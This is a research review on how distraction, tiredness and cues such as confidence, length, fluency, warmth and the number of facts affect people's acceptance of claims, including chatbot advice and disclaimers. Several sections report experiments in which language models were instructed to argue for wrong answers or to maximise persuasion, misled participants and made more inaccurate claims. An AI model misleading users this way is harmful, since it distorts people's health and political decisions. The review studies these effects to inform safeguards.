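Other critics doubt that people start by believing everything they understand. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's theory comes from studies that used made-up facts, which nobody could have known to be false. In their own work, which Pantazi and colleagues summarise, reading a false statement interfered with giving a positive response in an unrelated task, as if people had rejected the statement automatically. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* reviews other evidence that people can reject false information spontaneously.

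In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but mistook true statements for false ones more often when they were implausible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people initially accept every statement.

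The theory still has supporters. For *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 70 people during a "shell game". They interpret extra brain activity during rejection as evidence of a separate step in which people stop believing something. But the activity could mean only that rejecting a statement takes effort, whether or not the person believed it first.

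Rejecting a statement can take extra effort, at least when it is plausible and a label is the reader's only reason to doubt it. People with relevant knowledge may reject the same statement immediately, even when they are busy. For most people, the claim that a supplement is safe to take with a particular drug could take that extra effort to reject, because it sounds reasonable and they would have to look it up to know otherwise.

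### The parallel with a disclaimer

A chatbot's disclaimer gives readers less help than the labels in these experiments. The red text identified each false sentence, so readers only had to disregard it. A disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes applies to the whole answer, most of which may be correct, so readers have to find any errors themselves. Distraction could therefore make a disclaimer less useful even if it does not make people worse at rejecting sentences they know to be false. But a user can act on a general warning without finding the error, for example by asking a pharmacist.

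In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, some participants read a fact-check of a false claim that was new to them, either with full attention or under cognitive load. Those who read it with full attention later believed the claim less than people who had seen no fact-check. Among those who read it under load, the fact-check did not reduce belief, but it did not increase it either. Confirming a true claim raised average belief in both conditions, from 4.03 to 5.49 with full attention and to 5.11 under load, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

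This resembles Gilbert's finding that load interfered with "false" labels but not "true" ones. It also raises doubts about disclaimers, because people under load were shown the correction and apparently got no lasting benefit. That correction was a fact-check of a specific claim, which a standard chatbot disclaimer does not provide.

### Headlines judged in a hurry

In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked people to judge the accuracy of true and false news headlines. Participants first answered against a deadline while holding something else in memory, then reconsidered each headline without either constraint. A comparison group answered only once, with no constraints.

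People believed false headlines more in their hurried answers than in their reconsidered ones, and more than the comparison group did. Belief in true headlines did not differ in the same way. Extra thought therefore made people more accurate rather than more sceptical of everything. This supports forced pauses more than a general fall in belief would have, because a safeguard that made people doubt good advice could also harm them.

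The experiment imposed load and a deadline together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers also asked everyone to judge accuracy, which may have made them think more carefully than they would about headlines at home. Extra time would help readers less if they lack the knowledge to spot an error, such as one about an unfamiliar drug interaction.

### Medical experts with ten seconds to decide

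The clearest evidence on time pressure and AI advice comes from experts examining images, not from people talking to a chatbot. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half the group had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half the images.

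The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's estimate moved between the two rounds:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Here "first" is the person's estimate without AI, "final" is their estimate with AI, and "AI" is the system's estimate. The vertical bars give the size of each difference, ignoring its direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, the AI's estimate is 40 percent, and the pathologist settles on 30 percent. The final estimate is 10 points from each of the others, so reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's.

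Average reliance rose from 0.48 without a deadline to 0.54 with one, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). In a separate model that treated the final estimate as a weighted mixture of the person's own estimate and the AI's, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the person's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

These figures may overstate the change. Two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart would differ somewhat even without AI, and the formula counts that difference as reliance. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could raise the reliance score without any extra trust in the AI and, in the other model, lower the weight on a person's first estimate.

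Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases in which the AI's error led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up at least 25 percent of the sample, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (about 7 percent) without a deadline and the same number with one. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. This difference warrants further study, but 19 cases in each condition are too few for a firm result.

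Relying more on the AI may also have been sensible. Without AI, the deadline increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, the error was 11.7 points without a deadline and 12.2 with one. Experts with both the AI and a deadline were more accurate than experts with neither, even though the AI made substantial errors on about half the images.

Earlier findings on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found more reliance and another that found less. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, a deadline did not clearly make people defer more. The pathology system gave estimates and visual explanations but did not argue. The results might differ for a chatbot that answers objections, or for users with no expertise.

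### AI-written falsehoods and simulated readers

Chen and Chiu (2026) studied how audiences respond to health misinformation written by language models. According to Glinkowski (2026), in *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, they found that cognitive load influenced how vulnerable people felt to it. Feeling vulnerable is not the same as being misled, since someone could feel safe and still accept a false claim.

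Glinkowski's bachelor's thesis (Delft University of Technology, June 2026) tested whether cognitive load affects judgements of truth. Its 159 "participants" were AI personas, invented young adults with listed traits such as education and trust in AI. GPT-5.5 Thinking played each persona and judged ten AI-written statements, half of them true. One group of personas had no extra task. Another first removed tags from a sentence. The high-load group also reversed the sentence's word order and wrote the numbers from minus five to five in words.

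Average accuracy was 87 percent with no load, 84 percent with low load and 80 percent with high load. Only the high-load group differed significantly from the others. That group was also slightly less confident, but the personas' willingness to share the statements did not change.

These results come from a model simulating distraction, so they are not evidence about distracted people. The high-load prompt told the model that its attention was "partly occupied", that it should answer quickly and that it might miss words such as "always" or "guaranteed". A fall in accuracy could therefore mean that the model followed these instructions. The prompts for all the groups also told the model to use the known truth of each statement only for scoring, which implies that it had the correct answers while it simulated the judgments.

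Other details also suggest role play. All 53 personas in the high-load group rated the load they felt at exactly 6 out of 7, which would be very unlikely among real people. In trial runs, a smaller model got every answer right despite the load. Adding more personas would not solve the problem, because the same model and prompt would still produce them. Glinkowski accepts that the thesis is not direct evidence about young adults, and says the project used personas because it did not have ethical approval for a study with people.

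### An experiment that could answer the question

An adequate experiment would use real people and independently vary their cognitive load, the quality of the AI's arguments and whether there is a safeguard, such as a warning. With two versions of each, researchers would need eight groups.

Distraction may have opposite effects on strong and weak arguments, as it did in the 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock. Researchers who mixed the two could find no average effect and wrongly conclude that distraction is harmless. They should also include true claims, to see whether the warning makes people reject good advice.

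The most important question is whether distraction changes the benefit of a warning, and answering it takes a large sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false answer misleads 40 percent of readers, distracted or not, and that a warning lowers this to 30 percent among attentive readers but only to 35 percent among distracted ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit for attentive readers at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 350 people with the warning and 350 without it. To have the same chance of detecting that distraction halves the benefit, they would need about 2,900 people in each of four groups. Testing strong and weak arguments separately would double the number of groups. Having each person judge several answers could reduce the number of people needed.

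The timing of the second task would also matter. If it runs only during the AI's answer, people may still have full attention for the warning that follows, but if it continues throughout, it can affect how they process both. Researchers should therefore record whether people noticed the warning, how much of the answer they remember, whether they believe the claim and what they decide to do. They should also keep participants who fail attention checks in the main analysis. Distraction makes such failures more likely, so excluding these participants would leave a "distracted" group made up mostly of people the task did not distract.

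## Tiredness

Tiredness lasts until people rest, while the effects of a second task or a deadline end with the experiment. People can become tired from losing sleep, doing hours of demanding mental work, or being awake at an hour that does not suit their body clock. There is fairly good evidence that sleep loss makes people easier to influence, though none of it involves chatbots. The evidence on mental fatigue is much weaker than it looked 20 years ago. Studies also suggest that good arguments have less effect on people at the time of day when they are least alert.

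### Giving in after a night awake

In the 1990s, the psychologist Mark Blagrove began testing whether sleep loss makes people give in to leading questions. *Interrogative suggestibility* (Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe, 1994) used the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes the test. An examiner reads out a story and asks 20 questions about it, then tells everyone that they made mistakes, however well they did, and asks all 20 again. The "yield" score measures how readily people accept leading questions, and the "shift" score measures how often they change their answers after the criticism.

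The sleep-deprived people in the 1994 study remembered the story less well and reacted more slowly. In 1996, Blagrove reported that sleep-deprived people also yielded to leading questions more often than rested people. Frenda, Patihis and colleagues, in *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details*, note that the two groups took the test at different points in their daily body-clock cycle, a serious flaw that could explain some or all of the difference. The tired group may also have gone along with the questions without remembering the story any differently.

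A later experiment avoided the timing problem. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had 88 students do computer tasks over several sessions and repeatedly warned them that pressing the Escape key would destroy study data. Half then slept for eight hours in the laboratory, and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers showed all the students a statement that falsely accused them of pressing the key a week earlier, and asked them to type their name beneath it to confirm that it was accurate.

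Eight of the 44 rested students (18 percent) signed at the first request, compared with 22 of the 44 who had stayed awake (50 percent). After a second request, the totals rose to 39 percent of the rested students and 68 percent of those who had stayed awake. The odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high without sleep (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). The students had earlier attempted three puzzles of the kind Shaw and Nave later used, including the bat-and-ball problem. Sleep loss had a larger effect on those who had given more of the tempting wrong answers.

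Students could sign without believing the statement. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, distinguish false confessions that people make to escape pressure from those they come to believe, and argue that sleep loss could increase both. A student who had been up all night had a good reason to finish the paperwork quickly, and nobody had told the students what would happen if they signed.

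A chatbot user is under less pressure than someone being interrogated, because they can close the app. They also ask the questions rather than answer them. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* summarises the theory behind Blagrove's test, in which people give suggestible answers only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner and feel they are expected to know. Someone asking about a supplement is uncertain and may trust the chatbot, but has no need to seem knowledgeable. Interrogation is a poor model for a user who reads one confident answer and believes it. It is closer to the situation of a user who objects to an answer, is told they are mistaken and is too tired to keep arguing.

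Technology Networks' *Sleep deprivation doesn't make criminals spill the beans* describes a study in which people who had lost about a night's sleep over two days disclosed less about their past illegal acts when interviewed. Krizan and Curran report that sleep loss makes people avoid effort. This could explain both results, because recounting real offences takes more effort than signing a false statement.

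### Taking advice after a night awake

An experiment on advice comes closer to what happens with a chatbot. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the flight distances between pairs of European cities, saw an adviser's estimates, and then gave final estimates of their own. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours, and the rest had slept normally.

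The advice supposedly came from two earlier participants. One had ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy, with estimates off by 16 percent on average, and the other had ranked 52nd, with estimates off by 55 percent. The students knew both ranks and saw which adviser had made each estimate. The table shows the average weight they gave the advice. As with the reliance score for the pathologists, 0 percent means keeping their first estimate and 100 percent means adopting the adviser's.

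| Adviser | Rested students | Students awake all night |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | 47% | 53% |
| Ranked 52nd | 22% | 34% |

Overall, the sleepless students gave advice a weight of 43 percent, and the rested students gave it 34 percent. Most of the difference came from how they weighed the weaker adviser's advice. The difference for the better adviser was not statistically significant on its own.

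Relying more on advice did not clearly harm the tired students. Their first estimates were off by about 52 percent, compared with 46 percent for the rested group, a difference that could be due to chance. With the better adviser's help, the error in both groups fell to about 23 percent. Even the weaker adviser, who was about as inaccurate as the students, slightly reduced the average error in both groups. Combining two independent estimates of similar quality often improves on either one. Like the pathologists who relied more on AI when they had a deadline, tired people may benefit from relying on a good source.

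The result is also relevant to safeguards that tell users how reliable a source is. Rested students gave the better adviser 25 percentage points more weight than the weaker one, and sleepless students gave it 19 points more. This suggests that tired people can still use such information, though somewhat less fully. However, some of the weaker adviser's estimates must have looked implausible, so students could have discounted them without thinking about the adviser's rank.

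Häusser and colleagues expect sleep loss to have a larger effect when advice is more directive than a bare number. A chatbot's recommendation is usually more directive, and it comes with reasons. The students in their study also had the advisers' ranks from the start, whereas a chatbot user has to find and read a warning. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* (Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues, 2018), students who had stayed up all night were more likely than others to skip instructions and to rate an unattractive product as poor quality despite a favourable review. The study had only 39 students, and the comparison group had slept for less than six hours on average, so it is modest evidence that tired people miss warnings and judge by appearances.

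A safeguard could ask users whether they are tired, but it is unclear how well people can judge their own tiredness. Krizan and Curran conclude that people have limited insight into how much sleep loss impairs them. Yet *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (Blagrove and Akehurst, 2000) reports that 48 people awake for 29 to 50 hours underestimated how well they had done on reasoning tests. In the confession experiment, students who rated themselves very sleepy were more likely to sign, whether or not they had slept in the laboratory.

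### Sleep loss and false details

Other experiments test whether false information changes what people remember. Participants see an event, read an inaccurate account of it and then take a memory test. In the study by Frenda, Patihis and colleagues, students saw photographs of incidents such as a thief stealing a woman's wallet. Some saw the photographs in the evening, before a night with or without sleep, and others saw them the next morning. Everyone read the inaccurate account in the morning.

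Students who had stayed awake all night formed more false memories than those who had slept if they saw the photographs in the morning, but sleep made no detectable difference if they saw them the evening before. One explanation is that tired students took in the photographs poorly and had little memory of them to contradict the false account, while students who saw them when alert remembered them better. If so, a tired user would be most at risk from false claims about things they are learning for the first time. The comparison is imperfect because students who slept after seeing the photographs also had a chance to consolidate their memories of them.

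The same paper reports a survey of 193 students that shows how much the form of a question can matter. In a questionnaire, 54 percent of those who had slept five hours or less said they had seen video of a plane crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, compared with 33 percent of the others. No such video exists. In a follow-up interview, the difference disappeared, with figures of 21 and 20 percent.

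Few chatbot users have been awake all night, so studies of partial sleep loss are more relevant to them. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, limited young adults and adolescents to five hours in bed for seven nights. Both groups were more likely than well-rested people to include misleading details in their answers, and so were young adults who had gone one night without sleep.

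Research on beliefs outside the laboratory is weaker. In PsyPost's *Sleep-deprived minds are more likely to believe in conspiracy theories*, researchers report from their own work that people who slept badly believed more conspiracy theories. Depression explained much of the link. The researchers acknowledge that the findings do not show cause and effect, since stress could both disturb sleep and make conspiracy theories more appealing.

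### Mental fatigue and ego depletion

For about 20 years, the main theory of mental fatigue was "ego depletion". It holds that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, so people who have just used a lot of it have less left for the next task. Resisting a message might use the same supply, because people have to think of objections and weigh them against what they read.

Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, gave participants a task that either did or did not demand self-control, then had them all read a message in favour of a policy they opposed. Those who had done the demanding task resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were poor. This pattern, which would worry a designer of AI safeguards, resembles the 1976 finding that distraction made weak arguments more persuasive.

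Two large projects have since cast doubt on the theory. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported an experiment that 23 laboratories had run with 2,141 people. A demanding first task lowered self-control on a second task by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had long supported the theory, then led a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. It was published in 2021 and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

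Neither project measured persuasion, so neither directly refutes Wheeler and colleagues. But their explanation depends on the first task weakening self-control, and the large tests suggest that such tasks hardly do so. If the effect on persuasion were also about 0.06 standard deviations, a researcher would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A clear effect in a much smaller experiment reflects either an unusually powerful task or chance. The 2007 result should carry little weight until someone repeats the experiment on a large scale.

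The same caution applies to the three ego-depletion studies in *When attitudes and habits don't correspond*, by Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, which had 98, 104 and 137 participants. Depleted participants agreed more with a persuasive message but were no more likely to change their behaviour. If that is right, a tired person might accept a chatbot's case for taking a supplement and still not take it.

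Ego-depletion experiments cannot support claims about how easily people are persuaded after work. They also don't rule out an effect, because their tasks usually last minutes, and eight hours of difficult work may affect people in ways that a few minutes of self-control do not.

Field data cannot easily isolate the effect of tiredness. A 2011 study of more than 1,000 parole rulings in Israel found that judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Many people took this as proof that tired or hungry judges default to refusing. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to come last in a session. Another critic showed that judges could produce much of the pattern by avoiding long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer. Chatbot logs have the same weakness, since the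 people and questions that appear at midnight differ from those at noon.

### The wrong time of day

Some people are most alert in the morning and others in the evening. In 2005, Robin Martin and Claire Marrington reported that people were more persuaded by a message when they read it at their best time of day. This may be because the message was convincing and alert people thought about it more, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that alert people are better at resisting persuasion.

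Martin and Martin (2013), in *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change*, tested this explanation by giving 220 people either a strong or a weak case against voluntary euthanasia, at 9 a.m. or 7 p.m. The strong case changed attitudes more than the weak one when people read it at their best time of day, but the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference at their worst.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts this for people who are not thinking much about a message. It does not mean they were easier to persuade overall. Martin and Martin found more attitude change at people's best time of day, so a strong argument seems to have persuaded some of them less when they were at a low point. A well-argued warning would presumably be less effective then too.

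Cues may have more influence when tiredness weakens the effect of arguments. *The effects of optimal time of day on persuasion processes* (Yoon, Lee and Danziger, 2007) studied adults over 60, most of whom do demanding tasks better in the morning. According to the summary quoted in *Is there an optimal time for persuading older adults?*, their attitudes in the afternoon depended more on how well a picture fitted the message, which is easy to process.

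### Whether tired people become stubborn instead

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes the idea that people with less capacity to think are more gullible. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that people by default distrust claims that conflict with what they believe, and need more sophisticated thinking to recognise a good reason to change their minds. Without that thinking, they should become more stubborn. One of his examples is the Korean War, when captors tried to convert exhausted American prisoners to communism and only about two dozen of several thousand refused to go home.

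Two findings fit this argument fairly well. People in the time-of-day studies were less moved by strong arguments at their low point of the day, and sleepless students were no more likely than rested ones to adopt false details about photographs they had seen while alert.

The advice experiment fits Mercier's view less well, since sleepless students moved further towards other people's estimates. But few students have firm beliefs to defend about the distance from Dublin to Helsinki. The confession experiment is a harder case for Mercier. Students had good reason to think they had never pressed the key, yet half of those without sleep signed the confession at the first request. A defender of Mercier could answer that they signed without believing it, which the experiment cannot rule out.

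The disagreement may therefore depend on what a person already believes. Tiredness could make a committed voter harder to persuade but still leave someone with no view on a supplement open to the chatbot's recommendation. A regular user may already believe that the chatbot is usually right, and falling back on that belief would mean accepting its answer. Stubbornness would also make warnings less useful, because a user who has already accepted a false claim would resist the correction.

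### Chatbot use at night

Usage logs give some idea of what people ask chatbots at night. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Religion and philosophy rose in the topic rankings overnight, and health was the most common topic on phones at every hour. In Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, questions about emotional health rose from 3.4 percent of health queries during the day to 4.3 percent in the evening and 5.2 percent at night.

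These figures are shares and rankings, so they do not show that more people ask such questions at night than by day. They also do not show who was tired, since an evening type may be alert at 11 p.m. and a morning type who slept badly may be tired at noon. *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs* notes that the health data do not record what users did after reading the answer.

No published experiment appears to compare how tired and rested people respond to persuasion by an AI. The closest evidence is the advice experiment by Häusser and colleagues, which used numbers from supposed human advisers. Researchers could repeat it with a chatbot that gives reasons and is sometimes wrong, and show a warning to half the participants. Keeping students awake cost Häusser and colleagues an extra €60 per student, but researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning people to use the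 chatbot at home at 10 a.m. or 11 p.m. They could also record how long each person had slept and whether they were a morning or evening type.

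## Confidence, fluency, length and volume of facts as cues

People who are too tired or distracted to weigh an argument can still notice that it sounds confident, reads easily or contains a lot of facts. These cues are often useful in human conversation, because people who know a subject can usually talk about it more confidently and at greater length. A language model can write this way about almost anything, even when it is wrong. Researchers have measured how strongly each cue sways people, but mostly with paid participants who were paying attention, so the effect on tired users usually has to be inferred from those results.

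### Confidence

The "confidence heuristic" is the tendency to assume that a confident speaker is a knowledgeable one. The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in 2004 by asking people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser with more extreme estimates, even though that adviser was overconfident.

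Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy works fairly well among people who deal with each other regularly. Someone who is sure of a fact often has a good reason, and someone who is confidently wrong may lose other people's trust. But a chatbot's tone comes from its training and instructions, and can stay the same when the model is close to guessing.

Advice from a model can also make users too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), some participants saw a model's answer along with its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.4 to 69.9 percent, but their confidence rose about twice as much, from 68.5 to 84.5 percent.

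Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested whether AI could persuade people better than humans who had money at stake. In the first of two studies, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others exchanged messages with either a person, who earned a bonus for persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

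| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. In a follow-up study, accuracy was 57.8 percent when DeepSeek v3 argued for wrong answers, compared with 75.3 percent among people working alone. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first study had, but was not significantly better than them at promoting right answers.

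Liu and colleagues then examined whether wording could explain Claude's advantage of roughly 8 percentage points. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", and more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely". The researchers estimated how much each of five features, including length and emotional tone, contributed to the advantage. Only the contribution from maximizers, about 1.4 points, was statistically significant.

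This is weaker evidence for the confidence heuristic than it seems, because the analysis was exploratory and nobody randomly varied the wording. DeepSeek also used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. The estimated contribution of length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero. In their 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, and that adjusting for such wording did not reduce AI's advantage. A confident tone may still sway readers, but emphatic words probably do not explain why AI persuades people better than humans do.

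A model can also lose influence by making confident errors. In the first study by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or roughly 14 points over the quiz. DeepSeek's fell by about 1.3 points per question. Neither model became significantly less successful at arguing for right answers, and the human persuaders' success rate did not decline at all. Quiz takers who remained at least 80 percent confident in a correct answer after Claude argued against it followed Claude's advice less often afterwards, with the rate falling from 72.6 to 60.5 percent.

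These results are more encouraging than those of Jones and colleagues, who found that people without feedback hardly took an assistant's record into account. One possible reason is that the quiz takers knew some of the answers and could recognise errors themselves. They may also have grown bored with the models' repetitive phrasing, but that should have weakened the truthful arguments too. This kind of protection requires people to notice an error and remember it, which may be harder when they are tired. It doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot only one question.

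If confidence makes an answer more persuasive, expressing doubt should make it less so. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 using a fictional AI search engine that helped people answer medical questions. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade* that first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced both trust in the system and agreement with its answers. Participants also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. A less personal phrase, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment predates current models, but how people respond to wording may have changed less than the technology.

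### Length

A long, detailed answer usually takes a person time and knowledge to write, so its length suggests effort. A chatbot can produce an equally long answer in seconds, even without enough reliable information to support it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied the effect of explanation length with 301 people in the United States. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now several generations old and answered 50 to 63 percent of the questions correctly. When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the answers' accuracy.

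In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The extra length could not have made the answers more accurate, because the model had chosen each answer before writing the explanation. But longer explanations had room for more reasons, and people may have responded to those rather than to length itself. People judged the answers more accurately when the confidence expressed in the explanation matched the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

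Longer AI arguments are not always more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 argued with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. The standard version lowered average belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to be concise cut its output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, and belief fell by 13.8 points. The difference between the two reductions was not clear.

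People defending a firm belief may read an opposing argument closely enough not to be impressed by its length. These participants had also passed attention and writing checks, and even the concise version was almost 600 words long. The experiment therefore shows little about someone with no firm view who glances at a long answer and assumes it is thorough.

### Fluency and repetition

Processing fluency is how easily people take in information. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people usually hear correct statements about everyday facts more often than incorrect ones, so ease can be a reasonable sign of truth. It can also mislead. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

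Clear prose used to be some evidence that a writer had taken care. It is weaker evidence with chatbots, which write grammatical, well-organised sentences whether or not their claims are true. They can also easily repeat a claim, for example by stating it in an opening summary, explaining it in the middle and restating it at the end.

People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, which is known as the "illusory truth effect". In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate how true plausible statements seemed on three occasions, two weeks apart, and found that ratings rose for repeated statements. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put the average effect at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

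Knowing the truth does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition, because they may not use what they know. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew, such as the claim that a sari is a pleated skirt worn by Scots.

Paying attention to accuracy can help people use what they already know. In experiments by Nadia Brashier and colleagues in 2020, participants first rated statements for either interest or truth. Repetition later made the statements more believable to those who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated truth and knew enough to recognise the falsehoods. However, the experiments used short trivia statements, while a chatbot's answer also supplies reasons and context.

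### Warmth and flattery

People may trust a friendly adviser because friendliness suggests good intentions. A chatbot's friendliness comes from how a company trained or instructed it and does not make its advice more reliable.

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of warmth by asking 407 people in the UK about a fictional city's budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants first read a recommendation from experts. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, drawing on the same set of arguments for everyone. One version of the assistant was warm, with emojis and praise such as "Great question". Another was tailored, explaining the arguments through the user's work, studies or hobbies. A third was both warm and tailored, and a fourth was neither.

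The plain version reduced confidence in the experts more than any other version. Adding warmth alone or tailoring alone weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding both weakened it by at most 4 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the analogies diluted the arguments. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, so extra length again did not help. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length and readability, so the cause is uncertain.

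None of these differences in style detectably changed people's decisions. In each group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. But the assistant spoke last, answered questions and encouraged people to reconsider the budget, while the experts provided only a written assessment. A fairer comparison would let the experts reply too.

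The experiment counts against the idea that a friendly tone always makes AI more persuasive. But it tested only a few stock phrases about the user's questions, and flattering someone's opinions could have a different effect. Tired people might also respond more to friendliness than these participants did.

### The number of facts

Someone who can cite many facts about a subject has usually studied it. Language models make this cue less reliable because they can produce many specific claims almost instantly, some of which may be false.

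The largest set of experiments on this cue appeared in December 2025 in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In the experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which between them argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. They also measured "information density", the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made in a conversation.

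Presenting facts was the most persuasive strategy the researchers tested, moving attitudes by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

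Newer models seem to make even more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot with the same persuasion instructions made 2.01 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The number of claims may also explain why limiting AI to human length and pace removed its advantage over coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the limit cut the average from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12.

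AI that made more claims was often less accurate. When the 2025 researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also estimated that an AI combining every method that increased persuasion would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across all conditions.

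This does not mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. One possible explanation, from the UK AI Security Institute's summary *How do AI models persuade?*, is that models run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

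Facts may also change what people think more than what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about an issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for changing behaviour. The kind of information probably matters, since the AI that raised donations in the Save the Children experiment used facts about what a gift would achieve.

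### Whether people weigh the facts or count them

People may be persuaded by facts because they weigh them and find them convincing. A longer list then gives them more reasons to agree and a better chance of finding one that matters to them. Or they may just notice that there are many facts and assume the case must be strong. Students in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment seem to have done this when the issue would not affect them, because nine arguments persuaded them more than three, almost regardless of quality. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the data from the 2026 experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

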